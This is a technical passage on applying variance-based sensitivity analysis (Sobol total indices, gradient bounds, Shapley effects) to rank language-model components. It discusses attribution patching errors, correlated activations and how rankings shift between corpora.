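To show that a component matters, we need a lower bound on T_i. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, obtain one for normal components from the average slope. Let u be f minus its conditional mean given every component but i, so that E[u²] = V_i. If component i has mean m_i and variance σ_i², integration by parts gives

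E[(X_i − m_i) u] = σ_i² E[∂f/∂x_i].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the left side is at most σ_i² V_i. Dividing by σ_i² and adding the upper bound gives

σ_i² (E[∂f/∂x_i])² ≤ V_i ≤ σ_i² E[(∂f/∂x_i)²].

The difference between the two bounds is σ_i² times the variance of the slope. If the slope hardly changes from input to input, the gradients determine V_i almost exactly. Morris's mean and standard deviation of the elementary effects contain much the same information.

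The lower bound is useless if positive and negative slopes cancel. Take f = x_1 x_2 with standard normal components. The slope with respect to x_1 is x_2, which averages zero, so the lower bound is zero even though T_1 = 1. Roustant, Gamboa and Iooss (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Generalized Chaos Expansions. Lower Bounds for Sobol indices*, improve it by adding a term for each pair of components:

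V_1 ≥ σ_1² (E[∂f/∂x_1])² + σ_1² Σ_j σ_j² (E[∂²f/∂x_1∂x_j])².

In the product example, the second derivative is 1 everywhere, so the new bound is 1, which is exact. The bound comes from projecting f onto a few uncorrelated functions that involve component 1. Each projection accounts for a separate part of V_1, so the parts can't add up to more than V_1.

For uniform components, the projections use the same cosine waves as the Poincaré inequality. If f = x_1 + a x_1 x_2 and both components are uniform on [−1/2, 1/2], the true V_1 is 0.0833 + 0.0069a². The lower bound from the first wave in each component is 0.0821 + 0.0067a², and the upper bound from ν_1 is 0.1013 + 0.0084a².

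A lower bound on one component's importance can also give an upper bound on another's. In the ripple example, the first wave shows that x_1 alone explains at least 93% of the variance. The terms that involve x_2 can explain at most the remaining 7%, so T_2 is at most 0.07, compared with the upper bound of 22.6 from ν_2. This argument needs a lower bound on the first-order index S_1, because the total indices of two components can include the same interaction terms.

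These estimates can require a lot of data. In a flood simulation with eight inputs, Roustant and colleagues found that their lower bounds were very uncertain with 100 samples and much less so with 10,000, where the uncertainties were very small. Many probe corpora are closer in size to 100 samples.

### Weighted inequalities

The upper bound is loose for a linear effect unless the component has a normal distribution. A remedy is to give some slopes more weight than others:

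Var g(X_i) ≤ C E[w(X_i) g′(X_i)²].

For a uniform component on [0, 1], Kucherenko and Song use w(x) = x(1 − x)/2 with C = 1. This gives the most weight to slopes in the middle of the range, because a rise there separates the inputs into two large groups. Their linear example attains equality, although they state that only constant functions do.

Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, show how to build such weights in general. Choose any increasing function g with mean zero and finite variance, subject to mild conditions at the ends of the range, and set

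w(x) = −(1 / (g′(x) ρ(x))) ∫ g(y) ρ(y) dy,

where the integral runs from the bottom of the range up to x. The inequality then holds with C = 1 and is exact for g. If g is a straight line, an exponential component with rate λ gets the weight x/λ, which removes the factor of four. The researcher can also estimate the component's actual average effect on f and, if it is increasing or decreasing throughout, build the weight from that.

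Weights also help with heavy-tailed distributions, whose very large values are too common for an ordinary Poincaré constant to exist. This may matter for neurons that are rarely active. Heredia and colleagues give weights for two heavy-tailed families, provided the variance is finite. These weights grow roughly with the square of the activation, so an estimate can depend heavily on a few extreme inputs.

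*On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) extends the approach to blocks of inputs that depend on one another within a block but not across blocks. The coordinates of an attention head's output vary together, so they form a block. In a flood model, the weighted bounds were more accurate than earlier unweighted ones. The method still requires different blocks to be independent, and attention heads that process the same prompt are not.

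No weight of this kind fixes the ripple example. With the weight x(1 − x)/2, the bound for x_1 falls from 1.15 to its exact value of 0.94, but the bound for x_2 falls only from 22.6 to 18.6.

### Attribution patching as a linearised swap

Interpretability researchers rarely compute ν_i. Their usual gradient score is attribution patching. For an activation a and its replacement a′, the score is

∇f(a) · (a′ − a),

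where ∇f(a) is the gradient at a. Unlike ν_i, this includes the size of the replacement, so it doesn't change if we rescale a neuron and its outgoing weights.

Its counterpart in sensitivity analysis comes from the resampling formula, V_i = E[(f(X) − f(X′))²] / 2. Replacing the change in f with its linear estimate gives

τ_i = E[(∂f/∂x_i)² (x_i′ − x_i)²] / 2.

This is the mean squared attribution-patching score, halved, when the replacement is an independent draw. Kucherenko and Iooss show that τ_i equals V_i if f is linear in component i. Averaging over x_i′ turns it into

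τ_i = E[(∂f/∂x_i)² ((x_i − m_i)² + σ_i²)] / 2.

The last factor is at least σ_i², so τ_i is at least σ_i² ν_i / 2. Combined with the Poincaré bound, this gives V_i ≤ (2C_i / σ_i²) τ_i. The multiplier is 2 for a normal component and 24/π², or about 2.4, for a uniform one, matching the values Kucherenko and Iooss report. So a small τ_i also rules out a component, under the same conditions as a small ν_i.

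A large τ_i is no better for ranking, as the ripple example shows:

| Quantity | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total index, T_i | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Derivative-based measure, ν_i | 1 | 19.7 |
| Upper bound, C_i ν_i / D | 1.15 | 22.6 |
| Weighted upper bound | 0.94 | 18.6 |
| Linearised swap, τ_i / D | 0.94 | 18.6 |

Actually swapping the activations would rank x_1 first, since this measures the change in f directly. The linear estimate extends the ripple's local slope across the whole distance between two activations, even though the ripple reverses direction after a very short distance.

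The screening guarantee applies to squared scores. Signed scores can cancel when averaged, as they do with real swaps. If f is linear, the average signed score over independent replacements is zero for every component, however important. Carefully matched clean and corrupted prompts avoid this problem because their differences have a consistent direction.

### How large the error is in language models

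*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared attribution patching with measured ablation effects in five small transformers trained on a bracket-matching task. The correlations were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59. Across the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model, the correlation was 0.05, though six points are few for a correlation. Attribution patching's estimates were also ten to a hundred times too small, an error that is hard to dismiss.

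McCann attributes the failure to training, which leaves the loss near a minimum where slopes are small and curvature dominates. That explanation applies to effects on the loss, but may not apply to effects on a logit difference, which training doesn't minimise. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at many points between the two activations, raised the correlation to 0.98 on Pythia-70m. This improvement is expected because the integral of the slope along the path equals the change in f.

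Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error with a Taylor expansion. Let δ = a′ − a, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the activation. The true effect minus the estimate is

½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where the remainder is at most proportional to the cube of the length of δ if the second derivatives change smoothly. Their correction adds the first term to the estimate. It doesn't require the whole matrix, since a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly.

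The curvature used must be that of the whole network downstream of the component. Zhang and Wang also tried the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, which is easier to compute. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). A correction based on the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

They tested the correction on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with up to 9 billion parameters. They measured error as the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. When δ is large, a single correction can overshoot, so they also split the replacement into five smaller steps and corrected each one. The table gives the errors in per cent for six of the combinations. In the "greater-than" task, the model must complete a span of years with a later year.

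| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

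The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception was Pythia-410M on indirect objects, where the correction more than doubled the error. On factual recall the gains were small even with five steps, and integrated gradients with ten points still left an error of 63.9% on Pythia-410M. An exact integral would leave no error, so either f changes very abruptly between the two activations, or the estimated and measured interventions differ in some way that extra steps can't fix.

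Errors in the estimated size of effects don't always change their ranking much. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, unrelated to τ_i) between attribution patching and true patching ranged from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 for factual recall on Gemma-2-2B, where the error measure was 52%. But individual components can be ranked far from their true position. In GPT-2's indirect-object task, head 11 of layer 4 has the 7th largest true effect. Attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th, which would exclude it from a 20-head circuit. The correction moves it up to 12th.

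Zhang and Wang look for such cases without patching every component by dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged were wrong by that much. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, correcting only the components above a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. Even a perfect correction would only recover the patching effect for the chosen pair of inputs, so it can't make a ranking less dependent on that choice.

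## When components vary together

The formulas and bounds for total indices assume that components vary independently, but activations computed from the same prompt don't. If a head and a neuron in a later layer both respond to French text, they are active on the same prompts, so knowing one activation tells you a good deal about the other.

### What happens to the variance shares

Hart and Gremaud show the difficulty using f = x_1 + x_2, where both components are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation ρ. Given x_1, the expected value of x_2 is ρx_1. The term for component 1 alone is therefore (1 + ρ)x_1, which includes the part of x_2 that x_1 predicts. Likewise, the term for component 2 is (1 + ρ)x_2. These terms add up to (1 + ρ)(x_1 + x_2), so the interaction term must be −ρ(x_1 + x_2), even though f only adds its two components.

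The three terms are correlated, so their variances no longer add up to D. If we use each term's covariance with f instead of its variance, the shares add up to 1, but a share can be negative, which is hard to interpret as a share of variance. At ρ = 0.9, the shares are 0.95 for each component and −0.9 for the interaction.

Only the definitions based on prediction still apply. S_i is the share of variance that we can predict from component i alone, and T_i = V_i / D is the share left unexplained when we know every other component. Both still lie between 0 and 1. However, S_i now includes the effects of other components that can be predicted from component i, while T_i excludes whatever part of component i can be predicted from the rest. In this example S_1 is 0.95 and T_1 is 0.05, so S_i can exceed T_i and the gap between them no longer measures interactions.

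### Three correlated components

In another example from Hart and Gremaud,

f = 1.5x_1 + 1.25x_2 + x_3,

where the components are normal with variance 1 and every pair has the same correlation ρ. V_i is the squared coefficient times the variance that x_i has left when we know the other two:

V_i = β_i² (1 − ρ)(1 + 2ρ) / (1 + ρ), with D = 4.8125 + 9.25ρ.

| ρ | T_1 | T_2 | T_3 | T_1 as a share of the three | S_1 |
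|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.110 | 0.071 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.47 | 0.95 |

T_1 falls because the other components predict x_1 better and because D grows as the components reinforce one another. At ρ = 0.9 all three indices are below the 5% screening threshold from the previous section, so a researcher who applied it would discard every component.

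The relative shares stay constant only because all the correlations are equal, which leaves each component with the same unexplained variance. Hart and Gremaud also give an example with unequal correlations,

f = 20x_1 + 16x_2 + 12x_3 + 10x_4 + 4x_5.

At full strength, x_1 has a correlation of 0.5 with x_2 and x_3 and 0.8 with x_5, x_3 and x_5 have a correlation of 0.3, and x_4 is independent of the rest. Their formula gives these total indices:

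| Correlations | T_1 | T_2 | T_3 | T_4 | T_5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Full strength | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.001 |

The order of the first four components reverses, although f is the same function in both rows. Component 4 moves to the top because no other component carries its information.

Components 1 and 2 have small indices at full strength, but their joint index is 0.42. If the components varied independently, the joint index could be at most the sum of the two individual indices, which is 0.03. The remaining components can make up for the loss of either one, but not of both. Adding up small indices is therefore not a safe way to decide how many components to remove.

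### Two ways to redraw a component

In the resampling formula, the new value of component i can come from its overall distribution, as in resample ablation with a random donor prompt, or from its distribution given the current values of all the other components. The two distributions are the same if the components are independent, but otherwise they can give very different scores.

An independent redraw can create combinations that the network never produces. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give a minimal case in which two variables take the values (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), but never (1, 1). Suppose the three pairs are equally likely and

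f = x_1 + x_2 + M x_1 x_2.

The last term is zero on every input that occurs, so M doesn't affect the output. But an independent redraw sometimes produces (1, 1), and the index of x_1 is then (3 + (1 + M)²) / 4, which is 1 for M = 0 and 25.75 for M = 9. A conditional redraw gives an index of 0.75 for any M. The dependence on M is a defect if we only care about inputs from P, but M would matter if deployment inputs included (1, 1).

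A conditional redraw leaves out influence that components share. In the three-component example at ρ = 0.9, it gives x_1 an index of 0.025, while an independent redraw gives 0.17. Both are below the 0.47 that x_1 would have if all three components were independent. The independent redraw gives a lower index because the denominator is still the correlated variance D.

Ablating an input can cause a large error even when its conditional index is low. Replacing x_1 with its mean causes an error of 17% of D, seven times T_1. The error falls to 2.5% only if the replacement is a prediction of x_1 from x_2 and x_3. Hart and Gremaud recommend this kind of replacement for correlated inputs, but standard mean ablation uses the same value on every prompt.

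An exact conditional redraw is useless for a real network. The other activations usually identify the prompt, so among 500 different prompts, the only donor that matches all of those activations will normally be the original prompt. The redraw then changes nothing, and every component gets a total index of zero. A usable version has to accept approximate matches on a chosen set of features. The score then depends on how close the match is, ranging from the ordinary resample ablation score with no matching down to zero with perfect matching.

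### An error bound for swaps

Guo and colleagues compare their swap index with an ideal index, the one that a component would have if all components were independent but each kept its own distribution. They prove that

|swap index − ideal index| ≤ (16B ε_int + 3ε_dep) / v_0.

Here B is an upper limit on the size of the outputs, and v_0 is a lower limit on the variance of f under independence. The fidelity error, ε_int, limits the root-mean-square difference between the network's outputs and those of the idealised function of its components, before and after a swap. The dependence error, ε_dep, limits how much the variance of f and the mean squared effect of a redraw would change if the components became independent. The bound also requires 4B ε_int + ε_dep to be at most v_0 / 2.

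The proof bounds the error in each of the index's two parts separately. The mean squared change is off by at most 8B ε_int + ε_dep, and the variance by at most 4B ε_int + ε_dep. Dividing one by the other counts the variance error twice in the total. With M pairs of prompts and K components, sampling adds an error of order √(log K / M) for the worst-estimated component. Using more prompts reduces only this sampling error, and closer matching reduces only ε_int.

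The bound is loose even in the three-component example. The swaps there are clean, so ε_int = 0. The dependence error, which is the amount by which correlation raises the variance, is 9.25ρ, and the bound is about 5.8ρ. At ρ = 0.1, the bound allows an error of 0.58 in the index of x_1, while the actual error is 0.08. Above ρ = 0.17, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. It is more useful for identifying the sources of error than for estimating their size.

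In GPT-2 small, Guo and colleagues excluded 3 of 72 combinations of component and task because the index was above 1, which is a warning sign. They excluded the first layer's attention block on the indirect-object task, and both its attention and MLP blocks on repeated patterns.

However, an index below 1 isn't evidence that the swap worked. For f = x_1 + x_2, an independent redraw gives each component an index of 1 / (2 + 2ρ), while the ideal index is 1/2. At ρ = −0.9, the redraw gives an index of 5, which triggers the warning. At ρ = 0.9, it gives 0.26, which is about half the ideal value but triggers no warning. The check can therefore detect this error when components largely cancel each other, but not when they reinforce each other.

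### What happens to the gradient bound

The bound T_i ≤ C_i ν_i / D can also fail when components are dependent, because the Poincaré constant of component i given the others can be much larger than its overall constant. Lamboni (2019), in *Integral equalities and inequalities*, makes independence the first assumption for bounds of this type.

Suppose a component's activations are uniform from 0 to 3 across the whole corpus. On English prompts, which make up two thirds of the corpus, they lie between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. On code they lie between 1 and 2. Let f be zero on code, and on English let it rise smoothly from 0 to 1 as the activation goes from 1 to 2. The slope of f is then zero on every prompt in the corpus, so ν_i = 0. The overall distribution has no gap and its constant is 0.91, so the bound gives T_i = 0. But the true T_i is 0.75, because f is 0 on the English prompts with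 low activations and 1 on those with high activations. A histogram of the component's activations over the whole corpus wouldn't show the gap in the English activations, because the code activations fill it.

Normally distributed components are easier to handle, because knowing the others cannot increase a component's variance. In the three-component example at ρ = 0.9, the overall constant gives a valid but loose bound of 0.17 on T_1, while the conditional constant gives the exact value, 0.025.

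### Scoring groups

One remedy is to score components that vary together as a group. The group's total index is the share of the output's variance that remains when we know everything outside the group. Adding a component to the group can't lower this index, so a value near zero rules out every member at once, even if the members are redundant with one another. In practice, a researcher would replace all the group's activations with those from a single donor prompt. This preserves the combinations of activations inside the group but can still create unnatural ones between the group and the rest of the network.

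Each additional group takes one more run per prompt. Testing a few dozen groups is practical, but testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads on 500 prompts would take about 5 million runs. Researchers therefore have to choose the groups in advance, for instance from correlations between activations. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, also object that a group's sensitivity index doesn't show how much each member matters.

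Gradients can bound a group's index too, if the group is independent of everything outside it. For a group with a joint normal distribution and covariance matrix Σ, an inequality that Heredia uses gives

V_group ≤ E[∇fᵀ Σ ∇f],

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the group's activations. The matrix accounts for correlations within the group, and the bound is exact if f is linear. A single constant in place of the matrix would have to be its largest eigenvalue. For 64 coordinates with variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.5, this is 32.5.

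For most other distributions, researchers must compute the constant numerically, which gets harder as the group grows. Heredia avoids this by using distributions with known constants, and estimates the bounds in a flood model from only 80 samples. No group in that model has more than two inputs, so the test provides little evidence about groups as large as an attention head.

### Shapley effects

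Shapley effects come from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Here the earnings of a set u of components are the variance of f that we can predict from them, val(u) = Var(E[f | X_u]). Imagine revealing the components one at a time in random order. The Shapley effect of component i is the average increase in predicted variance when we reveal it, as a fraction of D:

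Sh_i = (1 / dD) Σ_u [val(u ∪ {i}) − val(u)] / C(d − 1, |u|),

where the sum runs over all sets u that don't contain i, and C(d − 1, |u|) is the number of such sets with the same size as u. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1. If the components are independent, each effect lies between S_i and T_i, because the components in an interaction share its variance equally.

In the three-component example at ρ = 0.9, the Shapley effects are 0.344, 0.333 and 0.323. Redundant components can therefore still look important, but their Shapley effects barely reflect the differences between their coefficients.

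A component can also get credit for information that the network never takes from it. Iooss and Prieur consider f = x_1 with a second variable that f doesn't use. If the two variables have correlation ρ, the unused one has a Shapley effect of ρ²/2, or 0.405 at ρ = 0.9, even though its total index is zero and ablating it wouldn't change the output. Shapley effects are reasonable for measuring which variables carry information about the output, but misleading for finding the parts of a network that produce it.

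The problem is worse in a real network. Owen and Prieur prove that two variables have equal Shapley effects if each determines the other exactly. If every component has a different activation on every prompt in the corpus, then any one component's activation identifies the prompt and so determines the activations of all the other components. Each of the 144 heads would then have a Shapley effect of exactly 1/144, whatever the network does with that head's output. To get a more informative answer, a researcher has to limit how finely the activations distinguish prompts, for example by allowing only linear predictions.

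The effects are also hard to compute because their definition involves 2^d − 1 sets of components, about 17 million for 24 blocks and 2 × 10^43 for 144 heads. Sampling random orders avoids going through every set, but Iooss and Prieur still used 730,000 function evaluations for a test function with three inputs. They recommend replacing a slow function with a fast approximation. For the same test function, 200 runs were enough to train an accurate approximation, but the estimated effects quickly became less precise with smaller training samples.

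### Features of the prompt as inputs

The classical theory applies exactly if the inputs are features of the prompt that the researcher draws independently. For the indirect-object task, these could be the two names, the place, the object and the sentence template. The total index of "template" is then a true share of variance, and every run uses a prompt that the network can process normally. With 500 prompts and five features, estimating all the total indices takes 3,000 runs.

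These indices rank features, so learning about components takes a further step. Guo and colleagues do this by choosing donor prompts that share a particular feature with the original. When the donor shared the subject of the fact, the layer-9 attention block's swap index fell from 0.067 to 0.014, while the first MLP block's fell only from 0.214 to 0.172. This suggests that the attention block carries mostly information about the subject.

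Features of natural prompts don't always combine freely. For example, a city has a country but no employer. For this experiment, Guo and colleagues could use only 47 subjects that appeared with at least three relations, which gave them 150 prompts. Ordinary web text doesn't come with a list of independent features.

Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, construct independent inputs from dependent ones. They write each input feature as a function of the features that cause it and an independent noise variable, then score the noise variables. In their analogy, a relay runner is responsible only for the delay they add to any inherited from earlier runners. The method requires a causal graph of the features with no cycles and no hidden common causes.

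A component adds no randomness of its own, so applying this method to the components themselves would attribute all the variance to the prompt. Splitting the prompt into independent features avoids this problem. It also makes a change of corpus easier to describe, as a change in how often each feature value occurs and which values occur together.

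## How a change of inputs reorders the components

The ranking of components can change even if the network doesn't, because each index is an average over inputs. The examples below keep f fixed and change only the distribution of the activations, from P to Q. The components are independent and normally distributed throughout, so correlation between them does not cause the reversals.

### Spread

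Suppose two heads push a logit difference up or down, the first three times as strongly as the second:

f = 3x_1 + x_2.

For a sum like this, the total part V_i is the squared coefficient times the variance of the activation. On P, both activations have a standard deviation of 1, so V_1 = 9, V_2 = 1 and D = 10, which gives total indices of 0.90 and 0.10. On Q, the standard deviations are 0.2 and 2, so V_1 = 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 and V_2 = 4, which gives total indices of 0.08 and 0.92.

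The derivative-based measures do not show this reversal, because the slopes are 3 and 1 at every activation, so ν_1 = 9 and ν_2 = 1 on both corpora. The upper bound C_i ν_i / D does change, because C_i is the component's variance when the component is normally distributed. In this example, the bound equals T_i exactly. If f is close to linear, a researcher can therefore work out the ranking on Q from the gradients on P and the activation variances on Q, without ablating anything on Q.

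### The mean of an interacting component

Now let

f = x_1 x_2,

where both standard deviations are 1. On P, x_1 has mean 0 and x_2 has mean 3. The slope of f with respect to x_1 is x_2, so V_1 is the mean of x_2², which is 3² + 1 = 10. In the same way, V_2 is the mean of x_1², which is 1. D is 10, so the total indices are 1.0 and 0.1. If the means change places on Q, so do the indices.

Both components vary as much as before. Because x_2 multiplies x_1, the importance of x_1 depends on the typical size of x_2. A component can therefore move in the ranking when only another component's activations have changed. For example, if the mean of x_2 falls from 3 to 0 and x_1 stays as it was on P, both indices become 1.

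This time the ranking by ν_i does change, since ν_i is 10 for one component and 1 for the other, and these values swap when the means swap. Setting either factor to zero makes f zero, so under zero ablation the two components tie on both P and Q.

A neuron that switches others on and off can produce this pattern in a language model. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in layer 3 of Pythia-70M that is active on German text. Some neurons in later layers respond to short token sequences common in German and help to continue them, but they activate only if the German neuron is active. Their influence on the output should therefore be much larger on German text than on English text.

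The German neuron's importance also depends on the choice of text. Ablating it raised the model's loss by over 10% on German text from the European Parliament. On a set of three-token sequences, the increase was over 100%, but the researchers had selected these sequences because the model relied on the neuron to predict them.

### Rarely active components

Suppose a later neuron ignores x_2 until it exceeds 3:

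f = x_1 + 5 max(0, x_2 − 3).

x_1 and x_2 both have standard deviation 1, and x_1 has mean 0. On P, x_2 also has mean 0, so it exceeds 3 on about one input in 740. The table shows what happens as the mean of x_2 rises.

| Mean of x_2 | Inputs with x_2 above 3 | T_1 | T_2 | Upper bound on T_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.369 | 0.631 | 1.46 |
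| 3 | 50% | 0.105 | 0.895 | 1.31 |

In the first row, the total index and its gradient bound are both below the 5% screening threshold, which is correct because x_2 is negligible on P. But neither value applies to a corpus where x_2 is often above 3 and accounts for most of the variance.

A finite sample can hide even the small effect on P. There is a 51% chance that none of 500 prompts has x_2 above 3, in which case the estimate of ν_2 is exactly zero. Hart and Gremaud advise caution about an index near zero that grows when they perturb the input distribution. But their method reweights inputs already in the sample, so it can't reveal an effect that none of those inputs triggers.

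Kucherenko and Iooss also give a cruder bound based on the steepest slope, σ_i² M² / D. With M = 5, this bound is about 25 on P, so it would not rule out x_2. But a bound this loose would rule out very few components.

The result also depends on where the researcher takes the gradient. Let b = max(0, x_2 − 3) be the output of the later neuron, so that f = x_1 + 5b. If we treat b as the component, the slope of f with respect to b is 5 on every input, so ν is 25 on both corpora, even though b's total index on P is still only 0.005. A component that hardly varies on the probe corpus is therefore worth testing on other inputs if f has a steep slope with respect to its output.

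### A head that matters for code but not for prose

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) examines head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B on text from Wikipedia and code from GitHub. On Wikipedia, the head directs most of its attention to the start of the text, where there is almost nothing for it to copy, so it adds very little to the residual stream. On code, it attends to other tokens. Zeroing the head's output made predictions significantly worse on code but had little effect on Wikipedia text. A ranking by zero ablation on Wikipedia would therefore place the head near the bottom.

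The head is more like b than x_2, because its switch is internal and its output is small on prose. The output metric may still be sensitive to the head's output, so a gradient score computed on Wikipedia might not be small, though the ablation experiment doesn't show whether it is.

The same paper describes a one-layer transformer trained on a task that isolates the behaviour. After certain trigger tokens, the model has to copy an earlier token, and after all others it can predict the next token from the current one. Zeroing the attention layer made the copying predictions worse than random guesses but did not affect the others. In a corpus without trigger tokens, the attention layer would appear to do nothing.

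The researchers chose the Llama head because the condition that activates it is easy to describe, and they report that many other heads also depend on context. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, measured how many heads a model can do without on a given input. They tested 14 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and chose a new set of heads to zero for each input. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. This average doesn't distinguish heads that are always idle from heads that are idle only on some inputs, like the one in Llama. It does show that a head's activity on the current input helps in deciding whether to remove it. For most of the models, the best guide was the average size of the head's output compared with that of other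 heads in the same layer.

Single neurons can be just as specific to a context, but they may matter less in larger models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports neurons that are active almost only on French text, on code in the Go programming language, or on US patent documents. Zeroing one of these neurons raised the loss in its own context but barely changed it in others. Zeroing a single neuron raised the loss on French sequences by an average of 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. According to the paper, random samples will probably miss very rare features, so researchers need to look for them in text where they don't expect the neuron to be active.

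### The shared divisor

T_i = V_i / D can also change because D changes. Add a third component to the first example:

f = 3x_1 + x_2 + x_3.

On P, x_3 is constant, so x_1 and x_2 keep their indices of 0.90 and 0.10. On Q, x_3 has a standard deviation of 5, which raises D from 10 to 35. The indices of x_1, x_2 and x_3 become 0.26, 0.03 and 0.71. V_1 and V_2 haven't changed, and x_1 still has nine times the index of x_2. But x_2 is now below the 5% threshold, even though redrawing it moves the logit difference as much as it does on P.

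This could happen if P were entirely in English, Q contained several languages, and x_3 responded to the language of the prompt. A researcher who screened components on Q would discard x_2, which accounts for a tenth of the variance on P. A broad corpus is therefore not necessarily safer for screening than a narrow one.

Hart and Gremaud suggest dividing each total index by the sum of all the total indices. This cancels D and helps if every index shrinks by the same factor, as in the example with three equally correlated components. It doesn't help here because the components are independent and don't interact, so the indices already add up to 1. To compare x_1 and x_2 across corpora, it is better to report V_1 and V_2 themselves, in squared units of f, or their ratio.

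### Several changes at once

A real change of corpus usually alters spreads, means and D together. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) presents a method that searches for the combination of distribution changes that affects the indices most, while keeping the inputs independent. It calculates how an index responds to a small change in each input's distribution, moves the distributions in the direction with the largest effect, and reweights the existing runs to get the new indices.

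One of their examples is

f = 2x_2 exp(−2x_1) + x_3²,

where all three inputs lie between 0 and 1. To increase T_2, the method moved x_1 towards 0, where it multiplies x_2 by the largest factor. It also moved x_2 towards the ends of its range, which increases its variance, and x_3 towards the middle, which reduces that input's contribution to D. The position of x_1 alone has a large effect. If x_2 and x_3 are uniform, T_2 is 0.79 when x_1 is fixed at 0 and 0.06 when x_1 is fixed at 1.

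They also studied a simulation of a contaminant spreading through a moving fluid. It has nine inputs, each originally uniform within 30% of a nominal value. The strength of the source had the largest total index under these distributions, but dropped to fifth place under the perturbation that reduced its index the most. The perturbations changed only the probabilities within each input's range, so a large reordering doesn't require any input outside the original range. Three other inputs had little influence under the original distributions, and their indices did not change significantly under any perturbation.

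### The reference corpus in mean ablation

Mean ablation uses inputs in two places. One set of inputs supplies the average activation and another, which may be the same set, shows how much f changes. If f is linear in component i with slope β_i, replacing the activation with a constant c produces a mean squared change of

β_i² (σ_i² + (m_i − c)²),

where m_i and σ_i² are the component's mean and variance on the prompts used for testing. If c is the mean on those same prompts, the second term disappears and the score equals V_i. A mean from another corpus adds the squared difference between the two means.

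In the earlier example, f = 3x_1 + x_2, x_1 and x_2 both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the test prompts, and mean ablation gives x_1 a score of 9 and x_2 a score of 1. If the researcher instead takes the averages from a reference corpus where x_1 has mean 0 but x_2 has mean 4, the scores become 9 and 17. The ranking reverses even though the network, the test prompts and the total indices are the same.

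The signed average is even more sensitive to the reference corpus. If the reference means come from the test prompts, the average change in f is zero for both components. With the other reference corpus, the average change is still zero for x_1 but is 4 for x_2. The signed average therefore measures only how much a component's average contribution differs between the two corpora.

Sometimes a researcher wants to measure that difference. Quirke and colleagues tested the German neuron on German text but fixed its activation at its average on English text. The 10% increase in loss therefore measures the effect of making the neuron behave as it would on English. Using its average on German text would have preserved most of the signal that the text is German, and would probably have done less damage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* describes two ways a replacement can do damage, and the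 English average does both: it deletes information about the prompt and inserts misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing.

The choice of reference matters less when the two sets of prompts are similar. For the indirect-object task, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* ranks the components of GPT-2 small using average activations over either the task's own prompts or versions with random names. It compares each ranking with one obtained by patching in activations from the matching random-name prompt. The rank correlations were 0.825 for the task's own prompts and 0.833 for the random-name versions, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. Li and Subramani also use a reference set close to the task when they repeat their experiments with mean ablation, averaging over corrupted versions of the task's prompts.

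Inputs are much harder to match closely in open-ended text. *Thinking Sparks!* describes a pilot experiment on competition mathematics problems, where prompts vary widely in length, meaning and stage of reasoning. The researchers applied mean ablation to five heads they had linked to reasoning, and separately to five heads from the original model's circuit. Both ablations reduced the model's score from about 60 to about 50, so the test didn't distinguish the two groups. The researchers used zero ablation for their main experiments, and interpreted a large drop in score only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them.

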